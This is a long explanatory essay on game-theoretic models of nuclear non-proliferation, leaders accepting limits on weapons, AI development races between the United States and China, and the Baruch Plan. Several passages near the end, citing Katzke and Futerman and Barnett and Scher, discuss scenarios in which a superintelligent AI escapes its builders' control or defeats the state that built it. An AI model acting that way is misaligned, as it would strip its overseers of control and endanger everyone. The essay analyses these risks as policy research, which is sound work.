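In Verdier's model, the non-nuclear states come in pairs of local rivals. Building the bomb costs *c*. If only one state in a pair builds it, that state gains influence worth *z*, for a net payoff of *z* − *c*, and its rival loses *z*. If both build it, each gets −*c*, and if neither does, each gets zero.

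For example, if *z* is 8 and *c* is 5, a state with an unarmed rival gets 3 by building the bomb and 0 by abstaining. If the rival is armed, the state gets −5 by building and −8 by abstaining. Building is better by 3 in both cases, so both states build and get −5, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The nuclear powers can change the outcome by offering a reward *a* to a state that joins the treaty and threatening a sanction *d* against one that stays out. The state will join if *a* + *d* is at least *z* − *c*, which in the example is 3. A reward of 2 and a sanction of 1 would be enough.

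But a state can also join, collect the reward and build in secret. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors miss the cheating and *s* the penalty if they find it. Verdier's set-up implies that the state will comply only if (1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) is at least *z* − *c*. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the reward and the penalty must together be worth at least 6. Larger rewards or harsher penalties can therefore make up for poor inspections, up to a point.

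Countries differ mainly in *z*, the value of the local rivalry. If *z* is less than the cost of the bomb, a country needs no inducement to forgo it. Verdier thinks Mexico, Peru, Senegal and several others would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered. They were at peace with their neighbours, and joining gave them access to American fuel for their research reactors.

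A treaty with the same terms for everyone is easy to negotiate, but if it has to satisfy the most reluctant member, it gives less reluctant members more than they need to join. Suppose eight countries would join for a reward of 1 each and two would join only for 6. Offering all ten the same reward would take a total of 60. Offering 1 to every member and an extra 5 to each of the two reluctant countries would take 20, plus the trouble of negotiating two more agreements. The superpowers did something similar with their security guarantees and threats.

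South Korea was one of the countries that needed more than the treaty. When it announced it would buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from spent fuel, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction. The United States also promised to keep its troops in the country, and the purchase did not go ahead. Verdier describes a similar case in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. Norway had less to negotiate because NATO already protected it and it ruled out a bomb of its own. Sweden, which was outside the alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972.

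Some countries will not abstain under any combination of rewards and threats that the nuclear powers would be willing to use. India and Pakistan are bitter rivals, so each would demand a very large reward for abstaining, perhaps more than its abstention is worth to the nuclear powers. In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers leave such countries out of the treaty and punish some of them. A threat against holdouts influences other countries only if they believe it, so punishing a country that will not join anyway can still be useful. Verdier notes that governments often build a reputation for carrying out their threats by first imposing costly sanctions on someone.

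Kaplow (2015) gives another reason for uneven punishment. States that enforce the rules try to judge whether a violator would change its behaviour under pressure, and how much harm it would do if they let the violation pass. They look for clues in which non-proliferation agreements the violator has joined. A government that has joined most of them has shown more attachment to the rules than one that has joined almost none.

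Verdier expects the typical country to be less willing to give up the bomb than Coe and Vaynman do. In Coe and Vaynman's model, willing states abstain if others do, as Sweden said it would. In Verdier's, a state in a valuable rivalry wants the bomb even if its rival abstains, so someone has to reward or threaten it. How many rewards and threats collusion requires depends on how common each kind of country is. States with no serious enemy signed quickly, but that is weak evidence of how common each kind is, because those states would have signed in either model.

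### Suppliers who compete to sell

A country that wants nuclear weapons can turn to suppliers other than the superpowers for some of what it needs, as South Korea did with France. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear weapons spread largely through the trade in civilian nuclear technology, and spread faster when more countries compete to sell it.

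Her theory has buyers, suppliers and thwarters. The buyers she focuses on want a bomb or the ability to build one quickly. Suppliers export reactors, uranium, plutonium and training. The most sensitive exports are plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because either can produce the material for a bomb. The thwarters are the great powers, which try to limit what suppliers sell or insist on safeguards. Smaller countries may dislike proliferation just as much, but they lack the economic and military strength to restrain suppliers.

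Competition helps the buyer because a supplier that insists on strict conditions may lose the sale to one that doesn't. The buyer can ask for a lower price, better equipment or, most important for a weapons programme, fewer restrictions on use. Even when the buyer negotiates with one supplier at a time, that supplier knows it has rivals. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with access to ten suppliers could choose among 210 different groups of four to bid against one another.

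A supplier that refuses such a sale on its own may accomplish little, since the buyer can get the same plant elsewhere, and it loses a long-term customer to a competitor. The great powers therefore have to restrain all the significant suppliers at once, and a supplier's commercial rivals can be as much of an obstacle as its enemies. In 1975 the main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules.

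Gheorghe expects thwarting to work best when there is one great power and worst when there are several, with two in between. When there are two or more, it should also work less well the more intense their rivalry. As evidence, she counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers mostly failed to cooperate, two between 1975 and 1990, when their relations had improved, and one between 1991 and 2014, when the United States was the only superpower. South Africa gave up its weapons during that last period.

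The pattern fits the theory, but the first period includes the United States and the Soviet Union, and no agreement between superpowers could have prevented their bombs. Without them, five states got the bomb in thirty years, or one every six years, compared with one every eight years in the late Cold War. That difference is small, and one more nuclear state in the late Cold War would have reversed it. The drop after 1990 is larger. In Gheorghe's favour, many more countries had the industry to build a bomb by the 1980s than in the 1950s, so the same rate would be a greater success.

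Buying from suppliers is also only one route to the bomb. Gheorghe lists five others, including smuggling, capturing an enemy's facilities and development at home. She finds that the market contributed to the programmes of eight of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, though to varying degrees. A country that can make what it needs is much less vulnerable to an agreement among sellers, and a superpower would then have to rely on threats or rewards.

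### What breaks collusion

Collusion is most fragile when the third state is valuable to one of the rivals. In the illustration of relative gains, the two rivals had power of 100 each and could hold a third state at 20. If that state is a loyal ally of the first rival, their combined power is 120 against the second rival's 100 when the ally lacks the capability, and 150 against 100 when the ally has it. The first rival would therefore want its ally to have the bomb, and the second would want to prevent it. Roughly this reasoning led each superpower to give, or consider giving, nuclear help to selected clients in the 1950s.

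It assumes that the ally stays loyal. If the bomb makes the ally independent, as happened with France and China, the patron may get little of the extra 30 and may even face a new opponent. Coe and Vaynman's account depends on both superpowers learning this. A government that has not learned it, or that thinks its own ally is different, may still prefer to help that ally get the bomb.

Both superpowers applied the principle unevenly after agreeing on it. The Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's first nuclear test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help to balance China. After invading Afghanistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate the prospect of an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities, while the United States set aside its own objections to Pakistan's programme. Nuti, who relates these cases in Maddux and Macdonald, concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation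 only when they had nothing more urgent to deal with.

The danger may also be greater for one side than for the other. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. He thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could start a third world war. A superpower with this view will work hard to keep the bomb from one country and make little effort to stop another.

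Two superpowers can sometimes reach a deal even when one has more to lose. In the earlier example, coercing the spoiler takes 14. Suppose the first superpower would lose 12 if the spoiler succeeded and the second only 4. An equal split fails because the second would contribute 7 to avoid a loss of 4. If the first contributes 11 and the second 3, both gain. But if the second would lose only 1, their combined loss would be 13, less than the 14 needed for coercion, so no split would benefit both. Even when a deal is possible, the state with less to lose can demand something for its help, such as a concession in an unrelated dispute.

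With more than two great powers, each can pay a smaller share of the cost. Three powers that would each lose 10 could split the cost of 14 and pay less than 5 each. But any two of them could also do the job for 7 each, so each has a reason to wait for the other two. The third power could also undermine the other two by trading with the spoiler and protecting it. If this raises the cost of coercion to 24, the other two would have to pay 12 each, which is more than they would lose, so they will give up.

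An embargo depends partly on how many states could break it, and each new great power adds one. Snidal's result that relative gains matter less as the number of competitors grows might suggest that more great powers would make an embargo easier, but it concerns how willing states are to make deals with one another. The number of states that could break an embargo is also why Gheorghe expects a single great power to do best. It has to bear the whole burden, but no equal can rescue the countries it punishes.

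In her review of Coe and Vaynman, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would be as willing to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union was. Recent assessments are mostly discouraging. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, concluded that nuclear cooperation with Russia and China could still make the United States safer, but that their recent behaviour left few opportunities for it. Petrovics's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that both countries now obstruct sanctions they once supported, but argues that cooperation would serve the strategic interests of all three countries. Even so, cooperation might not happen, because each country might benefit more by leaving the work to the other two.

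## Why would a leading state accept limits on itself?

The United States and the Soviet Union could collude against other countries while keeping their own weapons. Limits on the leader itself are harder to explain, but it might accept them if a weapon would help weaker states more than it helps the leader, or if the race to build it could end in a disaster that hurts the winner as much as the loser.

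### Weapons that help weaker states most

In 1804 the British government hired the American inventor Robert Fulton, who had spent seven years in France working on a submarine and on what he called torpedoes. These were more like modern naval mines: cases of gunpowder that the crew of a rowing boat could let drift under an enemy ship. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and Fulton told its officials that his submarine was meant to help weaker navies attack stronger ones. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *catamaran expeditions* (1944), he put the price of one of his bombs at about £18. For the £120,000 that Britain spent on one of its largest warships, an enemy could buy more than 6,000 bombs.

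The prime minister, William Pitt, agreed to pay Fulton £40,000 even if a commission found the invention workable but unwise to use, provided he handed over all rights to it. Britain was partly paying to keep the weapon from France. Pitt also thought his navy could use torpedoes safely for the time being, because "the minor powers can draw no advantage from what is now known". Fulton agreed and said that other nations would probably need years to perfect a submarine.

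According to a footnote in Fulton's *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), Admiral Lord St Vincent, a former head of the navy, called Pitt an utter fool for supporting "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". He thought that if it succeeded, Britain would lose that command.

Later writers have changed the wording and the date. Lloyd's *The Torpedo* gives the wording as "those who commanded the seas" and dates the remark to 1804. But Fulton says he had just told St Vincent about blowing up the brig *Dorothea*, which he did in October 1805, so 1806 is more likely. They were also discussing torpedoes rather than the submarine. Only Fulton recorded the conversation, and he published it while trying to sell torpedoes to the US Congress, when a British admiral's fear of them would have helped his case.

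A leading state that gives up an equalising weapon still has to stop others from getting it, and Britain did not do this with Fulton's torpedoes. After Pitt died in January 1806, the next government refused to use a weapon that an enemy might easily turn against Britain. Arbitrators decided that keeping the torpedoes from France was not worth £40,000. Fulton left with about £15,000 and the right to publish, and his 1810 pamphlet included engravings of how the torpedoes worked.

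German submarines nearly defeated Britain in 1917 by sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed that every country abolish submarines, and offered to scrap its own large submarine fleet. The ban would have weakened Britain less than other countries, because it would still have had one of the two strongest surface fleets in the world. The French, who could not afford to match those fleets, replied that submarines were the natural defence of a weaker navy. The United States, Japan and Italy also wanted to keep theirs. On submarines, the conference produced only a treaty restricting attacks on merchant ships, which never took effect because France did not ratify it.

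President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 for similar reasons, but did not make this conditional on anyone else's agreement. His advisers doubted the weapons would be useful in battle, because they acted slowly and depended on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that an American programme would show weaker states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States then destroyed its stockpile.

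The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

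Most of the American reasoning still holds despite this. Nixon had not relied on Soviet restraint, and the United States could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Resuming production would have added little to what it had. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so by the same reasoning it should have been glad to give up biological ones. The argument explains why a leader may renounce a weapon, but it does not reliably predict what a rival will do. The Soviet programme also created the danger that Meselson had warned about. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make these weapons were suddenly short of money, and Western governments paid to find them civilian work.

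In both cases the leading state had a good substitute for the weapon it offered to give up. Britain had battleships, and the United States had nuclear weapons. It is hard to find a great power that gave up a powerful weapon without such a substitute. The United States has no substitute for advanced AI, which it expects to add to its military and economic lead, so this reason does not support a general limit on American AI. It better supports limits on narrower abilities. A model that can help an amateur spread a pathogen adds little to American power but could make a small group much more powerful, so the United States would lose little by forbidding its companies to release one.

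### When one state's accident harms its rivals

A leading state may also accept limits because an accident in one country can harm others. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, it might have destroyed an American city and started a war that neither government wanted. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that both countries benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

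More complex devices are harder to share. Hatz reviews a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing them requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods carries a further risk, because some of them also make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the United States helped China make its models safer in this way, it might also help China catch up.

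A leader gives up much less by sharing a safety device than by slowing down, especially when it fears that a rival will overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this fear could lead to a disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).

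The team with the highest capability minus safety level (*c* − *s*) wins, because precautions slow a team down. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. A team with a capability of only 0.7 can beat it by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4 but raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent.

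Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, it has added a risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all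 races end in disaster.

These cuts do not improve any team's chance of winning, because all the teams make the same cut. Each still wins 1/*n* of the time, as it would if they had all chosen total safety. An agreement to take full precautions would therefore remove the danger without putting any team at a disadvantage.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also show how the danger changes with enmity, the number of teams and what the teams know. With *μ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

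| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity and extra teams both increase the danger here. So does knowing rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that cutting its safety a little would put it ahead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader protects itself by lowering its own safety until the second team would no longer gain by undercutting it. That safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the leader's lead in capability and *e* is the level of enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

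More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of many teams is rarely weak.

In the same model, the leader has reasons to limit others as well as itself. The race is usually safer with fewer teams, which is a reason to keep third parties out. A larger lead also lets the leader take more precautions, which is a reason to hold back the main rival. But the leader could take the same precautions without a larger lead if enmity fell, and holding back the rival may well increase enmity.

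Later models partly confirm these results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They think information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether states discover that they are close or far apart. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard cuts corners when the rivals are very hostile and close together in the race. Hatz notes that their model also shows how safety work can backfire by encouraging states to use an immature technology sooner.

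### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile?

A government might think a disaster much worse than a hated rival's victory, though Armstrong and colleagues never treat it as worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing 0 and a disaster −400, and that each state gets 30 if both hold back. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if anyone races.

If two equally matched states race, each wins half the time when there is no disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p*, each can expect 50 × (1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 50 − 450*p*. Both would rather hold back when *p* is above 4.4 percent, because racing is then worth less than the 30 each would get by not racing.

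But if *p* is below 14 percent, each would do even better by racing while the other holds back. It would then win unless there was a disaster, and could expect 100 − 500*p*, which is more than 30. Between 4.4 and 14 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the local rivals in Verdier's model. Above 14 percent, each will hold back if it is sure that the other will.

The difficult part is being sure that the other state will hold back too. If it is going to race anyway, holding back means certain defeat without making a disaster any less likely, so racing is better. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a situation like this a trust dilemma. Suppose *p* is 20 percent. A state that holds back gets 30 if the other does the same and −80 if it doesn't. A state that races gets 0 if the other holds back and −40 if both race. Holding back is better only if the state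 thinks the other is at least 57 percent likely to do the same.

A leader needs more persuading to accept limits than a state level with its rival. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 80 − 480*p* from a race and prefers mutual restraint only when the danger, *p*, is above 10.4 percent. The laggard can expect at most 20 from a race, so it prefers mutual restraint at any level of danger. If *p* is 7 percent, the laggard will call for a pause and the leader will refuse, even if they agree about the danger. The leader may also suspect the laggard's motives, since at that level of danger the laggard would still cheat if the leader stopped.

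These thresholds depend heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Equal racers prefer restraint above | A leader prefers restraint above | Nobody cheats above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 10.4% | 14% |
| A disaster is worth −1,000 | 1.9% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| A disaster is worth −100 | 13.3% | 27.8% | 35% |
| Restraint is worth only 10 | 8.9% | 14.6% | 18% |
| Losing is worth −200 | 0% | 2.3% | 14% |

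In the last row, a worse defeat makes mutual restraint more attractive to both sides, since either could lose the race. This may be surprising, because people often say that states must race when defeat would be terrible. But a worse defeat also makes misplaced trust more dangerous. If *p* is 20 percent and losing is worth −200, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other will too, rather than 57 percent.

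The laggard prefers restraint at every value of *p* because restraint is assumed to be worth 30, more than a 20 percent chance of winning 100. If restraint were worth only 10, the laggard would prefer to race when *p* is below 2.4 percent. A government that expects AI to cure diseases or make its country rich may put a low value on restraint, because holding back delays those benefits too.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if one state races and 20 percent if both do. A state whose rival is racing would have an expected payoff of −40 whether it joined or stayed out. If joining raised the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, the state would do better to stay out and let the rival win.

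### A model with a laggard that keeps racing

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to examine when a ban on developing superintelligence would benefit two rival states. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant task. In the model, a safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a disaster can be larger than that. The other variables are the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about how hard superintelligence is to build.

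If a disaster would be harmful enough, both states pause. If it would be less harmful, both race, especially if they are almost level. For levels of harm in between, they may be in a trust dilemma. The leader may also pause while the laggard races, though the worked example rules this out. A pause in this model only handicaps a state, so a leader that is far enough ahead may still win after taking every precaution, while the laggard can win only by skipping them. Pausing alone is therefore not necessarily foolish for the leader, but it has to accept the risk of being overtaken and the danger that the laggard creates for everyone.

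Roussel and colleagues set the chance of disaster in a race at 15 percent. They base this partly on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those survey figures are shares of researchers, so turning them into a probability of disaster takes some judgement. They also mention that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In the worked example, neither state would cheat on a pause if the chance of disaster were 15 percent. At 5 percent, equal racers would only just prefer a pause, and a strong leader would refuse one.

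Governments act on their own estimates of the danger, accurate or not. Roussel and colleagues think a ban is becoming more realistic because people are growing more worried. They cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is better evidence of what scientists and voters think than of what officials in Washington and Beijing think, and those officials would have to agree to a ban.

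### Sharing technology to end a race

A leader may be able to persuade its rival to drop out of the race by giving it some technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when such a deal would last. In their model, two states do research over many periods. Each discovery is useful immediately and might also produce a transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI gains permanently, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

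Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Every time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing. The leader gives up extending its lead in return for certainty that it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

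In this model, money often works less well than shared technology at sustaining a deal. If the leader pays the laggard in cash, the gap between them keeps growing. Eventually the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal at the start or breaks it while it can still compete. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

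The size of the gap therefore matters. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries and take the small risk of losing. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up without one. If they are worth much more, the two states race whatever the gap.

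Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap allows a deal, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. The deal can even survive some secrecy, because a laggard that does research in secret has to fund it and may expose itself by causing an accident. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, the laggard may decide that cheating isn't worth it.

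Stafford and Trager see the nuclear treaty as a real example of such a deal. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and from 1967 the superpowers revised it to promise help with peaceful nuclear technology. But Swango found that joining the treaty brought little such help, which weakens the comparison, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that they disagree with him about the bargain. They also cite evidence that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, which is another weakness.

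A deal of this kind over AI would require the United States to give China some of the technology it now tries to withhold. It would require even more of China, which would have to let the United States reach the most powerful AI first. In the model, the game ends at that point, so the laggard can no longer punish a leader that stops sharing or uses its new power against the laggard. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy afterwards might prefer to race, even with a poor chance of winning.

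### If the winner could dominate everyone else

The strongest argument for racing is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to defeat any other state, even one with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in a widely read essay in 2024. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build an AI as capable as people. Supporters of such a project think that a race is inevitable and that trusting China to hold back would be naive.

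Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If China believed an American project would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to launch a preventive attack on American data centres and chip factories. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited.

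A leader could escape this danger if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the rival wouldn't be racing either. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but such a large project would be difficult to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader could lose. Each way out either conflicts with an assumption behind the race or removes much of the reason to race.

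The race could also end with people losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. Such an AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too quickly for rivals to keep up, and that rapid growth would also make it hardest to control. Even if the AI obeyed its owners, a few officials or executives would have enormous power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

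This argument is aimed at people who believe superintelligence would be decisive. It is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to improve gradually and strengthen the country's economy and army over decades, because other states would have time to adapt and nobody would need to attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish the usual American policy of keeping a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence, and say the United States can pursue the lead without the race. But a Chinese official may find it hard to tell which one the Americans are pursuing.

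### Why a leader might still choose to race

Many people think that the danger is small, or that a pause would be worse. When scientists and others called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out, as Roussel and colleagues recount, that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. This is mainly an objection to a pause by the United States alone, and the worked example leads to the same conclusion in that case, since the United States should race if China will race anyway. The objection is weaker against a pause that both countries join.

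Other supporters of racing take the danger seriously but trust the leader to manage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people treat the risk of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. Suppose, in the worked example, that the leader would cause a disaster 2 percent of the time if it won, and a careless laggard 20 percent of the time. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would then expect a payoff of 56 from racing, compared with 30 from restraint. If it were as careless as the laggard, it would expect −16 from racing. A careful leader also has a good reason to slow its rival down, since increasing its chance of winning to 95 percent would raise its expected payoff to about 82.

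This reasoning can justify racing, but only if the leader is more careful and can stay that way. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead cuts back on safety because a rival is close behind. A leader that starts with a 2 percent risk may therefore have a much higher one by the end. The laggard may also consider itself the more careful one. If both governments believe this, both will race, even though at least one is wrong.

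*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticises Aschenbrenner for not explaining how winning the race would make anyone safe. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. He seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was getting ahead. The United States would then have to pressure China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

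Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion from a much more pessimistic starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn how to control it. In their view, a US government project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into lasting dominance and prevent anyone in its own government from seizing power. Failing at any one could be catastrophic. They prefer an international halt, though they admit it would be difficult to arrange and would delay the benefits of AI.

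They do think such a project would be good at preventing proliferation, and they rate its risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low, because one government would control the most powerful systems. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. A leading state that worries mainly about third parties may therefore find racing attractive, while one that worries more about its own AI or a war with its rival has better reasons to accept limits.

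## How did the United States and the Soviet Union keep the bomb from others?

The United States and the Soviet Union were slow to work together against the spread of nuclear weapons. Until 1949 the United States tried to prevent a Soviet bomb, and in the 1950s each superpower gave some of its allies nuclear help. They agreed on a test ban in 1963 and on the core of a non-proliferation treaty in 1966, when both had large arsenals and neither could hope to disarm the other.

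### The Baruch Plan

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the lead the United States shared with Britain in developing the bomb would last three or four years at most. They expected an arms race to produce much bigger bombs, and thought that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could make anyone safe.

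In June 1946 the United States took these ideas to the United Nations. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority alone would research atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse. Inspection would be simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

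The authority's plants would be in many countries, where governments could seize them. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only twelve months if it seized a plant, or less if it had also prepared in secret. He therefore wanted violators punished swiftly, and insisted that no great power be able to veto the punishment in the UN Security Council.

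The United States would give up its own weapons last, ending production and disposing of its stock only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

This order was much less attractive to the Soviet Union, which had no bomb. It would have had to admit surveyors and inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States was still armed. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their bombs and know-how, and the Soviet Union would have lost several years of work. It would also have lost its veto over punishment in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates were attacking the proposal to remove the veto in private soon after Baruch's speech.

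Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Since only the United States had any, this would have disarmed it before anyone had checked whether other countries were building bombs.

Moscow later softened its position slightly. One of its scientific advisers warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose inspection itself, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But these were to be part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further, because the Soviet Union could block them in the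 Security Council.

A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's papers, cautions that Stalin's attention to the negotiations does not mean he wanted them to succeed. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up American weapons either.

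The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. From then on, the superpowers could ask other countries to go without the bomb while keeping their own, which made it much easier for the two to agree. The Baruch Plan had been the only serious attempt at a joint arrangement before the Soviet test.

### Help for allies

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted Mao Zedong's support in the communist movement and was willing to give up some control over China to get it. Soviet engineers also helped China start building a plant to enrich uranium.

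Khrushchev soon had second thoughts. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, risking a war with the United States that Moscow might have had to join. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China it would not deliver the bomb, citing its negotiations with the United States and Britain over a test ban. It withdrew its advisers the following year. China finished the work alone and code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks Moscow learned from this how a recipient could exploit nuclear assistance.

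The United States at first tried to keep nuclear know-how from spreading in Western Europe. According to Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald, it tried to stop Euratom, the European atomic energy community, from developing its own separation plant. But after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, President Eisenhower began to share weapons with the allies. CNA describes these weapons as nominally under American control but in practice available to allied forces if the Soviet Union invaded. Sharing was partly meant to make a European bomb unnecessary, but Nuti thinks it increased European interest in one.

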